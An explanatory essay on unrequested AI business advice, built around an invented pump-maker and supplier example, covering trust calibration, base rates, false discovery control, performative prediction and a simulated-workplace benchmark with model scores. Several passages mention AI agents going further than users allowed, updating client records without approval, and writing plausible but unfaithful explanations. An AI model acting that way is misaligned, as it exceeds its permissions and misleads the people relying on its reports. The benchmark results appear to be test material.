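# Trusting and checking AI business advice that nobody asked for

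## Systems that advise without being asked, and what it means to trust them

A proactive AI system looks for needs or problems and works on them without an explicit request. In a company, it might continuously read sales, purchasing or accounting records, pick out something that seems to need attention, and send a manager an unprompted recommendation, meaning a suggestion the manager didn't ask for. Most business software, such as search engines, spreadsheets and chatbots, is reactive and starts work when somebody types or clicks.

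Since the 1990s, researchers in human–computer interaction have studied when a program should take the initiative, mostly by weighing the benefit of help against the disruption of interrupting someone. Developers now use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, to build agents. These agents can also search databases, operate other software and send messages. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Proactive Service Agents*, that most of these agents still start from a person's instruction. Someone has already decided what is worth doing, and the agent works out how to do it. A proactive system also takes over part of the decision about what is worth doing.

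Recommendation software has also mostly been reactive. Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, describe classical recommenders, such as those that rank films or products, as making suggestions only on request. They say newer agent-based recommenders have the potential to raise questions and propose plans on their own, but they don't go further than that.

### One recommendation from start to finish

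Suppose a manufacturer of industrial pumps buys most of its cast-iron housings from a foundry, Corvane, and a smaller share from a competitor, Tarn. The manufacturer has given an AI system access to its purchasing, delivery and payment records and told it to look out for risks to production in general. One Monday morning, the purchasing manager is working on the travel budget when she gets a message from the system about Corvane, which she had not asked about. The system reports that Corvane's deliveries are slipping and that the foundry may be short of cash. It recommends moving 40 percent of next quarter's housing orders to Tarn before the order goes out on Thursday.

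Before Monday, the system first had to watch the data, which means pulling purchase orders, delivery entries and invoices into a form where a change in one can be linked to the others. *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (Kumar, 2026) describes one design for this, a network whose points are things such as contracts, tasks and people, and whose links are relations such as "owned by" or "depends on". Every change to the network leaves a time-stamped entry in a log.

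Kumar's system then looks for signals by checking the network against rules that people have written beforehand, such as whether a task has been blocked for more than 24 hours or a contract expires within seven days. The Corvane case has two signals. The average gap between promised and recorded delivery has grown from one day to six days over six weeks, and Corvane has asked for payment within 30 days instead of the usual 60.

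A six-day delay could raise several questions. Is Corvane failing? Has the manufacturer been ordering more than Corvane agreed to make? Has the manufacturer's own warehouse changed how it logs deliveries? Suppose that since the spring, warehouse staff have logged each delivery on the day they inspect it, which can be days after the truck arrives. The delay figures would then match the records but be wrong about Corvane. The system settled on the question about Corvane's health. Kumar's design leaves little need to choose a question, because each rule has one built in. An agent with a general instruction to look for risks has to frame the question itself, usually out of the manager's sight.

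The question then affects what evidence the system looks for. Having asked whether Corvane is in trouble, the system collects facts about Corvane (the late entries, the payment request and a testy email from March) but not the warehouse's memo on inspection dates. Kumar's design has a similar limit, set by a fixed rule. For each alert, it gathers everything within two links of the affected item, so it leaves out a memo three links away.

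In Tang and colleagues' account, the system then chooses among four options: staying silent, asking, assisting (with a suggestion or a draft that the person can reject) or acting. They give silence a value because waiting a week brings another week of deliveries to look at, and they think a system should speak up only when the best thing it has permission to do is worth more than keeping quiet. Asking the manager "Do you know why Corvane's recorded deliveries have slipped?" would have taken a minute of her time and might have brought the inspection dates to light. Tang and colleagues also insist that the system keep a separate record of what people have authorised. If the manager accepted the last three suggestions, the system may update its estimate of what she likes, but it may not conclude that she has allowed it to place orders.

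The last choice is when to show the advice, and to whom. Kumar has a formula for it:

score = 0.35 × urgency + 0.30 × relevance + 0.20 × fit with the person's role + 0.15 × confidence

Every term runs from 0 to 1. Urgency combines the severity of the problem with the closeness of the deadline. Relevance is 1 if the recipient owns the matter, 0.6 if the recipient's team owns it, and less for people further away in the network. Confidence is the share of data fields that are complete, multiplied by the share of the rule's past alerts that proved right. A person sees at most five alerts, each with a score of at least 0.45.

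In an invented example, the Corvane problem has a severity of 0.7 and a time pressure of 0.6, which gives an urgency of 0.91 under Kumar's settings. The purchasing manager owns the matter, her role fits at 0.8, a fifth of the data fields are empty, and the rule has been right 85 percent of the time. She scores 0.88, so she gets the message. The finance director, who is three links away and has a role fit of 0.3, scores 0.50 and also qualifies. If confidence were zero, the manager's score would drop to 0.78, still far above the threshold. Because confidence has a weight of only 0.15, doubt about the data can almost never block an alert that looks urgent and goes to the right person.

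A language model comes in only after the scoring, to write a headline, an explanation of two or three sentences and one or two next steps. In this design, "move 40 percent of orders to Tarn" would therefore come from the model at the end, and the 0.88 would measure how much the late deliveries deserve the manager's attention, not whether moving the orders is a good idea. Kumar's paper is a single-author preprint with three generic test cases, and firms may well build their systems differently, but it is unusually explicit about what each part does.

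### Five design choices

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request, and divides the design of a proactive system into five choices.

Task scope is whether the help is for the person's current task or a different one. The Corvane message was out of task because it reached a manager who was busy with a travel budget. Anticipation horizon is how soon the manager needs the result: immediately, later in the same stretch of work, or after it. Activation trigger is what makes the system start looking for something useful to do, which can be a person's request, an outside event such as a late truck, or a review that the system starts by itself. Processing timing is whether the work runs while the person is active or during what Oh and colleagues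 call sleep time, when it doesn't take computing power or attention away from anyone. If the system reviewed all suppliers on Sunday night and held the result for Monday, it triggered its own review and did the work in sleep time.

The fifth choice is intervention depth, or how far the system goes without a person. It has three levels. At "prepare", the system assembles a comparison of Corvane and Tarn and leaves it in a folder. At "suggest", it sends the Monday message. At "execute", it cuts the Corvane order and writes to Tarn. The right level depends on the person and the task as well as the quality of the work. One example from Oh and colleagues is an agent that is asked to fix one fault in some code and also repairs a second. Some programmers would want the second repair done, while others would want to see it first. In their study with human participants, trust fell sharply after an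 agent went further than the user had allowed, even though it had done the task correctly.

These choices also separate a proactive agent from three more familiar tools that could all have drawn attention to Corvane.

| | Task scope | Anticipation horizon | Activation trigger | Processing timing | Intervention depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed alert rule ("warn if a delivery is five days late") | One condition that a person wrote down | Fixed by the threshold | An event that a person named in advance | Whenever the rule runs | Usually a bare warning |
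| Dashboard | The charts a person chose | None; it displays past and present figures | A person opens it | Preset refresh | Prepare |
| Chatbot | The person's question | Usually immediate | The person's question | While the person waits | Usually suggest |
| Proactive agent | Chosen by the system within the firm's limits | Estimated by the system | An event or the system's own review, and sometimes a request | Working hours or sleep time | Any level the firm permits |

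People often group fixed alerts with proactive agents because both reach the manager before she has asked anything. Tang and colleagues exclude fixed alerts. A timer "speaks first", they write, but a person set its trigger beforehand, so it has no decision left to make. They call an intervention proactive when the system introduces something the instruction did not already entail, could have done otherwise, chooses based on its estimate of the user's aims and the consequences, and acts for the benefit of the user or a shared task. Kumar's design is a borderline case by this test because people write the rules and the scoring determines only which alerts reach which desk.

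Chatbots can also give advice that nobody asked for. If the manager asks one to check a Corvane invoice and it adds that the foundry's deliveries are slipping, she has received an unprompted recommendation within an answer she requested. Researchers disagree about whether clarifying questions are proactive. Tang and colleagues count a question as proactive when the answer can change what the system does next, whereas Oh and colleagues leave the clarification of vague requests to a separate field.

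Autonomy is also different from proactivity. An agent told to find a replacement for Corvane might contact twenty foundries over a weekend without checking back, but it would still be reactive because the manager set the goal. A system that sends her one unrequested message is proactive, even if it can do nothing else.

### What vendors are selling

Several large software companies now sell products of this kind. The descriptions below come from the makers, who have an interest in them.

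Salesforce, which sells customer-relationship software, has a product for wealth managers called Agentic Advisor. Almazora (2026) covered the launch on 18 June in *Salesforce launches Agentic Advisor as AI notetakers threaten CRM dominance*. According to Salesforce's *Meet Agentic Advisor*, its agents monitor household portfolios, take in data from the institutions that hold clients' assets and track tasks, all without waiting for a prompt. The feature most like the Corvane example is Run My Day, which picks out clients "at risk" and opportunities for the adviser's morning. Salesforce scheduled it for July or August 2026. A tool that looks for trends and risks across all of an adviser's clients was still "coming soon" at the announcement.

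Salesforce promises that the human professional remains the "final decision-maker" at all times, but its description of the meeting tool is looser. It says "follow-through is automatic" when a client meeting ends. The tool writes a summary, assigns tasks and updates records, but Salesforce mentions the adviser's approval only for the summary. Updating a record without approval may be harmless for a calendar entry, but it is less obviously harmless for a client's stated appetite for risk, which later advice will draw on.

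Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns, describes proactive agents as working in a loop of sensing, reasoning, planning and acting. People set the parameters and areas of focus. Within those limits, a sales agent might find deals that have gone quiet and draft follow-up messages, and an IT agent might start diagnosing a fault before anyone reports an outage. Preset instructions determine whether an agent recommends or acts, so a person may have made that decision weeks earlier, when choosing the settings.

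Microsoft's products are the closest to the pump maker's system. Microsoft (2026) describes supply-chain agents that do anything from monitoring conditions to initiating actions, while people handle oversight, exceptions and strategy. Its Procurement Agent, in public preview, reads suppliers' messages and identifies the production orders and customer commitments at risk, and Microsoft says humans stay "in control". The Supplier Communications Agent, which chases vendors about unconfirmed or late orders, can be set to send its emails right away or save them as drafts for a person to review. At one customer, the New Zealand farm-supply cooperative Farmlands, staff approve the changes that suppliers ask for. Microsoft reports that the agent automates half of the cooperative's purchase-order email and expects it to save about 20 hours a week. That forecast covers only time saved, and doesn't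 show whether a firm using such agents would be right to move its orders away from a supplier.

### Trust and its neighbours

Whether the purchasing manager should believe the Monday message depends on several things that everyday speech runs together under the word "trust".

Reliability is how often, and under what conditions, a system's advice is correct and repeatable. If the pump maker's system issued 50 supplier warnings last year and 40 were right, it might have been right in 38 of 40 warnings about late deliveries but only 2 of 10 about a supplier's finances. The Corvane message contains both kinds of claim. If the system recommends moving 40 percent of orders on one run and waiting on the next, using the same records, the manager's advice depends on which run she sees. A system can also give the same advice every time and still be wrong, for example if it misreads the inspection dates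 the same way every Sunday.

Trustworthiness is wider and covers all the properties of a system that would justify trust in it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research from aviation, factories and elsewhere, sorts the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is the track record, here the 40 out of 50. Process is whether the method suits the situation, and a method that mistakes inspection dates for arrival dates does not. Purpose is whether people are using the system for what its designers built it to do. If the designers built the pump maker's system to forecast stock levels, judging Corvane's solvency is outside its purpose, however good the forecasts have been.

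Trust, on the other hand, is the manager's confidence in the system and her willingness to rely on it, whether or not the system deserves it. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what she then does, and it doesn't always match her trust. She might believe the message but leave the orders alone because Tarn has no spare capacity, or doubt it but move them anyway because it is late on Thursday and she has no time to check. So a log that shows managers accepting 90 percent of a system's advice records their reliance but doesn't directly measure their trust.

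Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It would be over-reliance to drop Corvane because of a change in the warehouse's paperwork, and under-reliance to ignore the message when Corvane really is about to close. People have long made both mistakes with older machines. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in while a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

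Lee and See's remedy is to match trust to the system's capability, which they call calibration. People tend to misuse a system they trust beyond its capability and to leave it unused if they trust it too little. Calibration includes functional specificity, meaning that trust differs between parts of the system. The manager should have a lot of confidence in the claim about deliveries and very little in the claim about cash. It also includes temporal specificity, meaning that trust changes when the system's capability changes. Hers should have dropped in the spring when the warehouse changed its entries, though she would have needed to know about the change. Even with trust perfectly calibrated to the overall record, a manager who correctly believes that four in five warnings are right still cannot tell whether a particular warning is wrong.

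Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a conference paper on AI agents, links it to over-reliance, in which people defer to a system's output even when they have evidence against it. Suppose the foreman at the loading dock tells the manager that Corvane's trucks have been arriving on time, but she still acts on the system's message to the contrary. The bias can also lead her to fail to act. If the system sends nothing about the firm that supplies her bearings, she may assume the firm is fine and stop checking, a habit that is easy to fall into when a system volunteers warnings.

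An explanation, the set of reasons that comes with a recommendation, is faithful if it states what actually produced the recommendation. An unfaithful explanation can sound plausible even if every statement in it is true. For example, the Corvane alert might fire only because of the recorded delivery dates. The language model that writes the message has access to the whole Corvane file, and it opens with the request for earlier payment, which is true and makes a better story. The manager calls Corvane's finance office and learns that the foundry asked all its customers for 30-day terms. She concludes that she has dealt with the system's reason for concern, although the payment request played no part in the alert and nobody has looked at the delivery dates.

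## How the lack of a question changes the odds that advice is right

When a purchasing manager asks whether a supplier is in trouble, she usually has a reason, such as a late truck or something she heard at a trade fair. Her question is itself evidence of trouble, because the suppliers people ask about are in trouble more often than suppliers in general. A system that checks every supplier unasked lacks that evidence, so a larger share of its warnings will be wrong even if its detection method is just as good.

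Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the difference. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of real problems and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound cases. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, also depends on π, the share of bad cases among those it examines:

precision = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of real problems, which is its recall, and 5 percent of sound cases. If a manager uses it to check a suspicion of a kind that proves right 30 percent of the time, its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or 88.5 percent. If it instead scans 10,000 cases of which 1 percent are bad, it flags 90 of the 100 bad cases and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Its precision falls to 90 / 585, or 15.4 percent, although its recall is still 90 percent.

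A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of a problem by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05). That turns the manager's odds of 3 to 7 into 54 to 7, but it turns the scan's odds of 1 to 99 into only 18 to 99. For 88.5 percent of its flags in the scan to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 12 of the 9,900 sound cases.

People tend to notice the low error rate and forget how rare the problem is, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on spotting malicious computer commands, gives an example from the security researcher Axelsson. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it wrongly comes up positive for 1 percent of healthy people. Even if the test never misses a sick person, only about one positive result in a hundred is right. Tang and colleagues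 want evaluations of proactive systems to first report how common real needs are, because accuracy alone is misleading when they are rare. In the scan above, a system that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate, which is higher than the 95 percent accuracy of the detector that finds 90 of the 100 problems.

The comparison assumes that the manager's question is informative and that the detector's evidence is new. If she asks about every supplier on the first of the month, her question about any one of them is not evidence of a problem. If she asked about Corvane, the pump maker's foundry, because of the late delivery entries, and the detector flags it because of the same entries, multiplying her odds by 18 counts those entries twice. The cases people ask about may also be harder, since a sound supplier that worries a manager is probably more likely to be flagged wrongly. But even if the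 detector wrongly flagged 20 percent of the sound suppliers she asks about, its precision would be 66 percent, still far above 15 percent.

### Looking for many things at once

So far the detector has looked for one kind of problem. A system with a general instruction to look for risks can test hundreds of patterns, such as late deliveries, odd invoice amounts, or a supplier's emails getting shorter. If it tests 1,000 patterns that are all due to chance, and accepts any that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, about 50 will pass. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. A manager who gets one message about Corvane can't tell whether the system tested one pattern or 1,000 before it found something to report.

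Requiring several coincidences at once gives much less protection against false alarms when any combination counts. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that tracks 1,000 yes-or-no indicators for each person, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching. An innocent person's chance of matching 15 indicators specified in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people in every million. If the system tracks 2,000 indicators and the threshold stays at 15, the same formula gives about 83,500 false alerts per million. The operator could raise the threshold, but would then miss more guilty people, whom Pollanen leaves out of the model.

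A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings that a procedure reports. Holding it to 10 percent means an average precision of at least 90 percent, if one counts a run with no findings as free of error. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use a method that treats evidence as winnings from a bet. Start with one dollar and bet against the claim that a pattern is mere chance. If the claim is true, the bettor should expect to end up with no more than the dollar, so large winnings suggest that the pattern is real. The method ranks all K patterns by their winnings and accepts the top k, for the largest k at which even the weakest of them has won at least

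K / (α × k)

where α is the permitted false discovery rate. If the system looked at 100 patterns and α is 0.1, a lone finding needs winnings of 1,000 dollars, while ten findings need at least 100 dollars each. Had the system looked at only ten patterns, a lone finding would need just 100. So the same evidence about Corvane can be good enough for a system that examined ten suppliers and too weak for one that examined a hundred. To apply the rule, the firm needs a record of everything the system examined, including the ideas it dropped.

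Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on language models that search for patterns of behaviour in other AI models. The subject differs from purchasing ledgers, but the searching model also makes up its own hypotheses. Without control, the search methods they tested often had false discovery rates between 40 and 95 percent. Setting aside half the queries to test the candidates on fresh data lowered the rate to around the 10 percent target, but the methods then found 36 percent fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries. The researchers' own method, DISCO, finds more true patterns under the same guarantee because it adjusts to the number of hypotheses tested instead of a maximum fixed beforehand.

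If control removed the same 36 percent of the supplier scan's true flags, they would drop from 90 to about 58, with about 6 false flags. Managers would have 64 messages to read instead of 585, but the system would miss 42 bad cases instead of 10. The real loss could well be higher for a business, because Madras and colleagues could put new queries to a model whenever they wanted more evidence, while the pump maker has one history of Corvane's deliveries and has to wait for new ones.

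### When a message is worth sending

Unrequested advice can be worth giving even when precision is low, because missing a bankruptcy can do far more harm than wasting a morning on a false alarm. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for weighing the two. Horvitz built it into LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email a user opened, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and could then open the calendar unasked.

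The rule has four outcomes, because the system either acts or doesn't, and the user either has the goal or doesn't. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. For business advice, let p be the probability that a recommendation is right. Let b be the net gain from a true recommendation, compared with silence when there was a real problem. Let c be the cost of a false one, compared with silence when there was none. Speaking has the higher expected utility when

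p × b > (1 − p) × c

and the two sides are equal at the threshold

p* = c / (c + b)

If a false recommendation wastes 2 hours of checking and a true one saves 6 hours, p* is 2 / 8, or 0.25. At 88.5 percent precision, a message saves about 5 hours on average, so the system should send it. At 15.4 percent, a message wastes about 46 minutes on average. The whole scan would save 540 hours on its 90 true flags and waste 990 hours on its 495 false ones.

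The threshold depends on what the system proposes to do. If it moved the Corvane orders by itself, and a mistaken move took 40 hours to undo while a correct one still gained 6, p* would be 40 / 46, or 87 percent. In Horvitz's account, the threshold also rises when the user is concentrating on something else, as the manager was on her travel budget. He also recommends that a system do less when it is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The equivalent for Corvane would be to report the late delivery entries and leave out the 40 percent.

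His third option is to ask the user first. Asking usually does less harm than acting if the user doesn't have the goal, but it also helps less if the user does. Suppose a needless question takes the manager 15 minutes, and a question about a real problem saves 5 hours, compared with 6 for acting. Asking is then better than silence when p is above 4.8 percent, and acting is better than asking only when p is above 63.6 percent. The scan's flags are at 15.4 percent, so asking is the best option for them. Sending all 585 as questions would save about 326 hours overall instead of losing 450.

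Asking works only if the manager can answer. Tang and colleagues show that a question has no value as information if the answer would not change the system's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of what it might do next. "Is Corvane in trouble?" therefore has no value if the manager has no idea. Asking whether the way the warehouse logs deliveries has changed is much better, but the system would already have to suspect the warehouse.

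Two things make the rule harder to apply to a system that looks for problems on its own. First, LookOut only had to decide whether to offer one service. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory paper on proactive AI, describes this line of work as solving the problem for a candidate service within a bounded interaction. The pump maker's system also has to find the candidate. Second, LookOut's probability was about what the user wanted. The manager can want to hear about failing suppliers and still get a false warning, so p has to include precision, which her interest in the subject can't replace.

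The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If a system gives a 30 percent probability to flags that are right 15 percent of the time, they all pass the 25 percent threshold and lose money. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule for language-model agents on 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and daily life. Its threshold falls as the estimated need for help rises. With uncalibrated need estimates, the rule did worse than a fixed cut-off of 0.5. It caught 72 percent of the moments when help was welcome, against 92 percent for the fixed cut-off, and 32 percent of its interventions were false alarms, against 28 percent. The complete system, trained to give better probabilities, reduced false alarms to 23 percent. But these figures measure whether help was needed and likely to be accepted, which is easier to judge within minutes than whether a foundry is failing.

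### Advice with no request to check it against

A request gives people something to compare the answer with. If a manager asks which foundry can deliver 500 housings by June, she can check whether the recommended foundry makes that part and has the capacity to deliver on time. Oh and colleagues argue that when nobody requested the work, the system must not only do it correctly but also judge whether it is worth doing, when to do it and how far to go.

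This makes the word "right" ambiguous. Corvane might be short of cash, but too slightly to affect any delivery. The manager might have known for weeks. Or the warning might be correct but the remedy bad, because Tarn's castings crack. Suppose 30 of the scan's 90 true flags concern problems too small to act on. Then 60 of the 585 messages are useful, about 10 percent, although all 90 were factually correct. A system could even raise its precision by reporting more trivial matters that are easy to get right.

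Requested advice often lacks a clear standard too, because people make vague requests. "See if we have any supplier problems" hardly tells anyone what a good answer would be. For unrequested advice, a firm can write down a standard in advance, for example that a supplier warning counts as right only if deliveries slip by more than five days within the next quarter. This provides much of what a request would, but only for risks that somebody thought of. It helps little with unexpected findings, which are much of the reason for having a proactive system. Somebody has to judge afterwards whether such a finding deserved attention, and that person has already read the system's case for it. Counting how often managers accept the advice doesn't solve this problem because, as Tang and colleagues note, a high acceptance rate can come from persuasive defaults or from picking users who are easy to please.

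### Problems the system never raised

A manager who asks about Corvane, her bearings supplier, will notice if she gets no answer. But if a proactive system sends her nothing about Corvane, she can't tell whether it checked the company and found it sound, found something but scored it too low to send, or has no data on it. The firm can follow up the 585 flags to learn what share of them were right, but this won't reveal the 10 bad cases the scan missed among the 9,415 it didn't flag.

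The gap also affects what the system learns. It gets feedback when a manager rejects a poor suggestion, but none when it makes no suggestion and she needed help. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. If the system treats acceptance as success, it will increasingly offer advice when people readily say yes, and may neglect people who would have benefited from being interrupted.

Waiting for questions usually leaves more problems hidden than using a system that volunteers advice. If the system has checked a case and not flagged it, the case is also less likely to be bad. In the scan, the chance that an unflagged case is bad is 10 in 9,415, about a tenth of the original 1 percent. But for a supplier whose invoices arrive on paper and never reach the system, the chance is still 1 percent, and the manager gets no alert in either situation. If she has stopped checking for herself, she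 is worse off than with no system. Stricter filters leave more bad cases unflagged. With the false discovery rate controlled as above, 42 would go unflagged, and a firm that looked only at its alerts would see only an improvement. To find those bad cases, it would have to sample the cases that the system didn't flag.

### Advice that changes the evidence

Suppose the manager follows the system's advice and moves 40 percent of the orders to Tarn. Corvane loses its largest customer's business, runs out of cash and closes in the autumn. The warning now counts as correct in the firm's records, even if Corvane was healthy in the spring.

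*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Advice nobody asked for is especially prone to this because its purpose is to make people do something they weren't planning to do. If the firm cut its orders from all 495 sound suppliers that the scan wrongly flagged, and a tenth of them got into trouble as a result, the records would show about 140 correct warnings out of 585. Measured precision would rise from 15 to 24 percent, entirely because of harm the system had caused.

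Retraining the system on the new data doesn't necessarily expose this. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With numbers that fit their formula, the coin would come up heads 70 percent of the time if the forecast had no influence. When the forecast does influence the coin, repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 75 percent, and the coin then comes up heads 75 percent of the time. They call such a forecast performatively stable. Anyone who checks it against the results will find it accurate, though 5 of the 75 percentage points come from the forecast itself.

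A harmful system can therefore look good after a firm adopts it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer clinic that reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it, even though their tumours respond better to it. They die sooner than they would have, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model seems to tell them apart at least as well as before. Conversely, if doctors give effective treatment to the patients at highest risk, more of them survive and the model that found them looks worse. Likewise, if a manager pays Corvane early and keeps it in business, the records will show a false alarm. The paper's proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating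 everyone or no one. They show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its adoption, adopting it changed nothing, so it was useless for decisions.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about retraining. He assumes that each outcome is a mixture of a stable signal, such as a supplier's underlying health, and the influence of the current forecast:

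expected outcome = α × stable signal + β × forecast

α is the strength of the signal and β is the strength of the feedback. When the feedback reinforces the forecast and the training procedure penalises large forecasts by an amount δ, retraining converges to α / (1 + δ − β) times the stable signal if 1 + δ is greater than β. This holds even when the feedback is much stronger than the signal. For example, with α at 0.2, β at 1.5 and δ at 3, the forecasts settle at 0.08 times the signal.

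So the system could learn which suppliers are in worse shape than others, which is very useful. But its forecast probabilities would be far too low to use directly as p in Horvitz's rule. The ranking can also be wrong if the feedback differs between cases, for instance because losing an order hurts a small foundry more than a large one. And the result applies to a model that people keep retraining on many outcomes, so it may not apply to a language-model agent that sends a few supplier warnings a year.

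It also leaves open whether the advice made anyone better off. To learn that, the firm needs to know what would have happened without the advice, but it sees only one outcome for each supplier. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. For example, a manager who acts on every warning never sees what happens to a flagged supplier when she does nothing.

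### Finding what nobody would have asked about

The best argument for scanning is that people ask about very few cases. Suppose managers ask about 100 of the 10,000 cases, and 30 of those are bad. The detector confirms 27 of the 30, at 88.5 percent precision, but the company's other 73 bad cases go unfound. Scanning the remaining 9,900 cases finds 63 of these. It also produces about 492 false flags, so only 11.4 percent of the extra flags are correct. This is a fairer measure of what the scan adds than 15.4 percent, which includes problems managers were going to ask about anyway.

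The gain outweighs the false flags when

π × recall × b > (1 − π) × false-flag rate × c

where the rates belong to the cases that the scan adds. The firm should count b only against what would have happened otherwise. If somebody would have found the problem a week later, the gain is a week's head start. With c at 2 hours, the 63 extra finds would have to save about 16 hours each to pay for themselves.

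It doesn't take much to turn the result around, as the full scan of 10,000 cases shows:

| Full scan | True flags | False flags | Precision | Net hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above (1% bad, b = 6, c = 2) | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | −450 |
| 3% of cases are bad | 270 | 485 | 35.8% | +650 |
| The detector wrongly flags 1% of sound cases | 90 | 99 | 47.6% | +342 |
| A false flag takes 15 minutes to dismiss | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | +416 |
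| A true flag saves 20 hours | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | +810 |

Scanning at low precision therefore makes sense when problems do serious damage and false flags are easy to dismiss. This is often the case in computer security. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* favours having human analysts sift through more false alerts over risking missing a real attack.

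I'd expect that to hold only while the analysts can keep up.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates that false-positive rates in cybersecurity fell about tenfold in nearly twenty years, but the volume of data grew by more than that. It also cites a survey in which 37 percent of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month. A correct flag doesn't help if nobody opens it. If the pump maker's staff have time for only 100 of the 585 flags and open them in no particular order, they will find about 15 real problems, fewer than the 27 they would have found by asking about 100 cases they already suspected. They would find more by opening the best-supported flags first.

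## Tests of AI agents in simulated workplaces

To weigh false alarms against missed problems, a firm needs to know how often each occurs. Most tests of language models can't measure this because they grade the answer to a prompt, which already establishes that there is something to do, what it is, and that it should be done now.

A test of the pump maker's system on the Corvane problem needs a clock, because a warning on Friday comes too late to change Thursday's order. It needs records that change over time, partly in response to the system. If the system asks the warehouse about inspection dates on Monday, a reply should be there on Tuesday. The test also needs a user who can be busy, say no, or lose patience after three bad messages. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proactive assistant can be tested faithfully only through interaction,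 because its behaviour affects what the user does next. Running such a test with real managers for weeks would be slow and hard to repeat, so researchers usually simulate everything, including the user.

An early attempt, *Proactive Agent* (2024), used a language model to generate events for an agent to react to. Nathani and colleagues point out that those events were only descriptions. Neither the user nor the agent operated any software, so the agent's proposals had no consequences.

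### Proactivity-Gym

Oh and colleagues, who set out the five design choices for proactive systems, also built a test called Proactivity-Gym. It has 124 tasks across ten scenarios in areas such as research, business, finance and shopping. Each scenario covers 7 to 10 simulated days, and some tasks come up only if the agent did something earlier.

In the shopping scenario, a user called Jordan asks on Monday whether a monitor costs £150. The records show that Jordan would also need a £10 cable, and that the agent can check stock from 9 o'clock on Tuesday. A good agent answers the question, mentions the cable and sets itself a reminder, because the Tuesday task won't happen without one. On Tuesday, Jordan has 20 minutes to spare, which isn't enough for both reviewing the purchase (10 minutes) and discussing the warranty (20 minutes). Orders close at noon but the warranty can wait up to 30 days,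 so the agent should raise the purchase now and put off the warranty until Sunday. By Sunday the price has dropped to £135, and the agent should prepare a claim for the £15 difference only if Jordan bought the monitor.

Each scenario has three versions, each with a different type of user. The Reviewer wants to approve changes beforehand, the Planner lets the agent prepare things within the task, and the Operator delegates certain actions completely, such as the £160 purchase. A fixed program decides whether the user approves a request, based on the time, the type of user, earlier decisions and the current level of trust. A language model only phrases the reply, so an agent can't get extra permission by being persuasive.

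There are four scores:

- Task capability runs from 0 to 100 and averages up to five parts for each task. Fixed rules check whether the agent found the necessary records, produced the required output and kept to any limits on content. AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' work, assess whether the work is correct and supported by what the agent saw, and whether it is complete and usable.
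- The timing score uses the one moment in each scenario when two tasks compete. The agent gets 1 if it takes up the urgent task and explicitly postpones the other, and 0 otherwise.
- Depth match is the share of tasks in which the agent went exactly as far as that user wanted.
- Judged trust is the AI judges' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how understandable, competent and reliable the agent seems, how attached the user would feel to it, and how much faith the user would have in it in new situations.

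A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. Oh and colleagues tested nine models with three harnesses. They ran 23 of the 27 possible combinations 90 times each, three times for every user in every scenario. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the harnesses.

| Model | Task capability | Timing | Depth match | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
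| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% | 1.85 |

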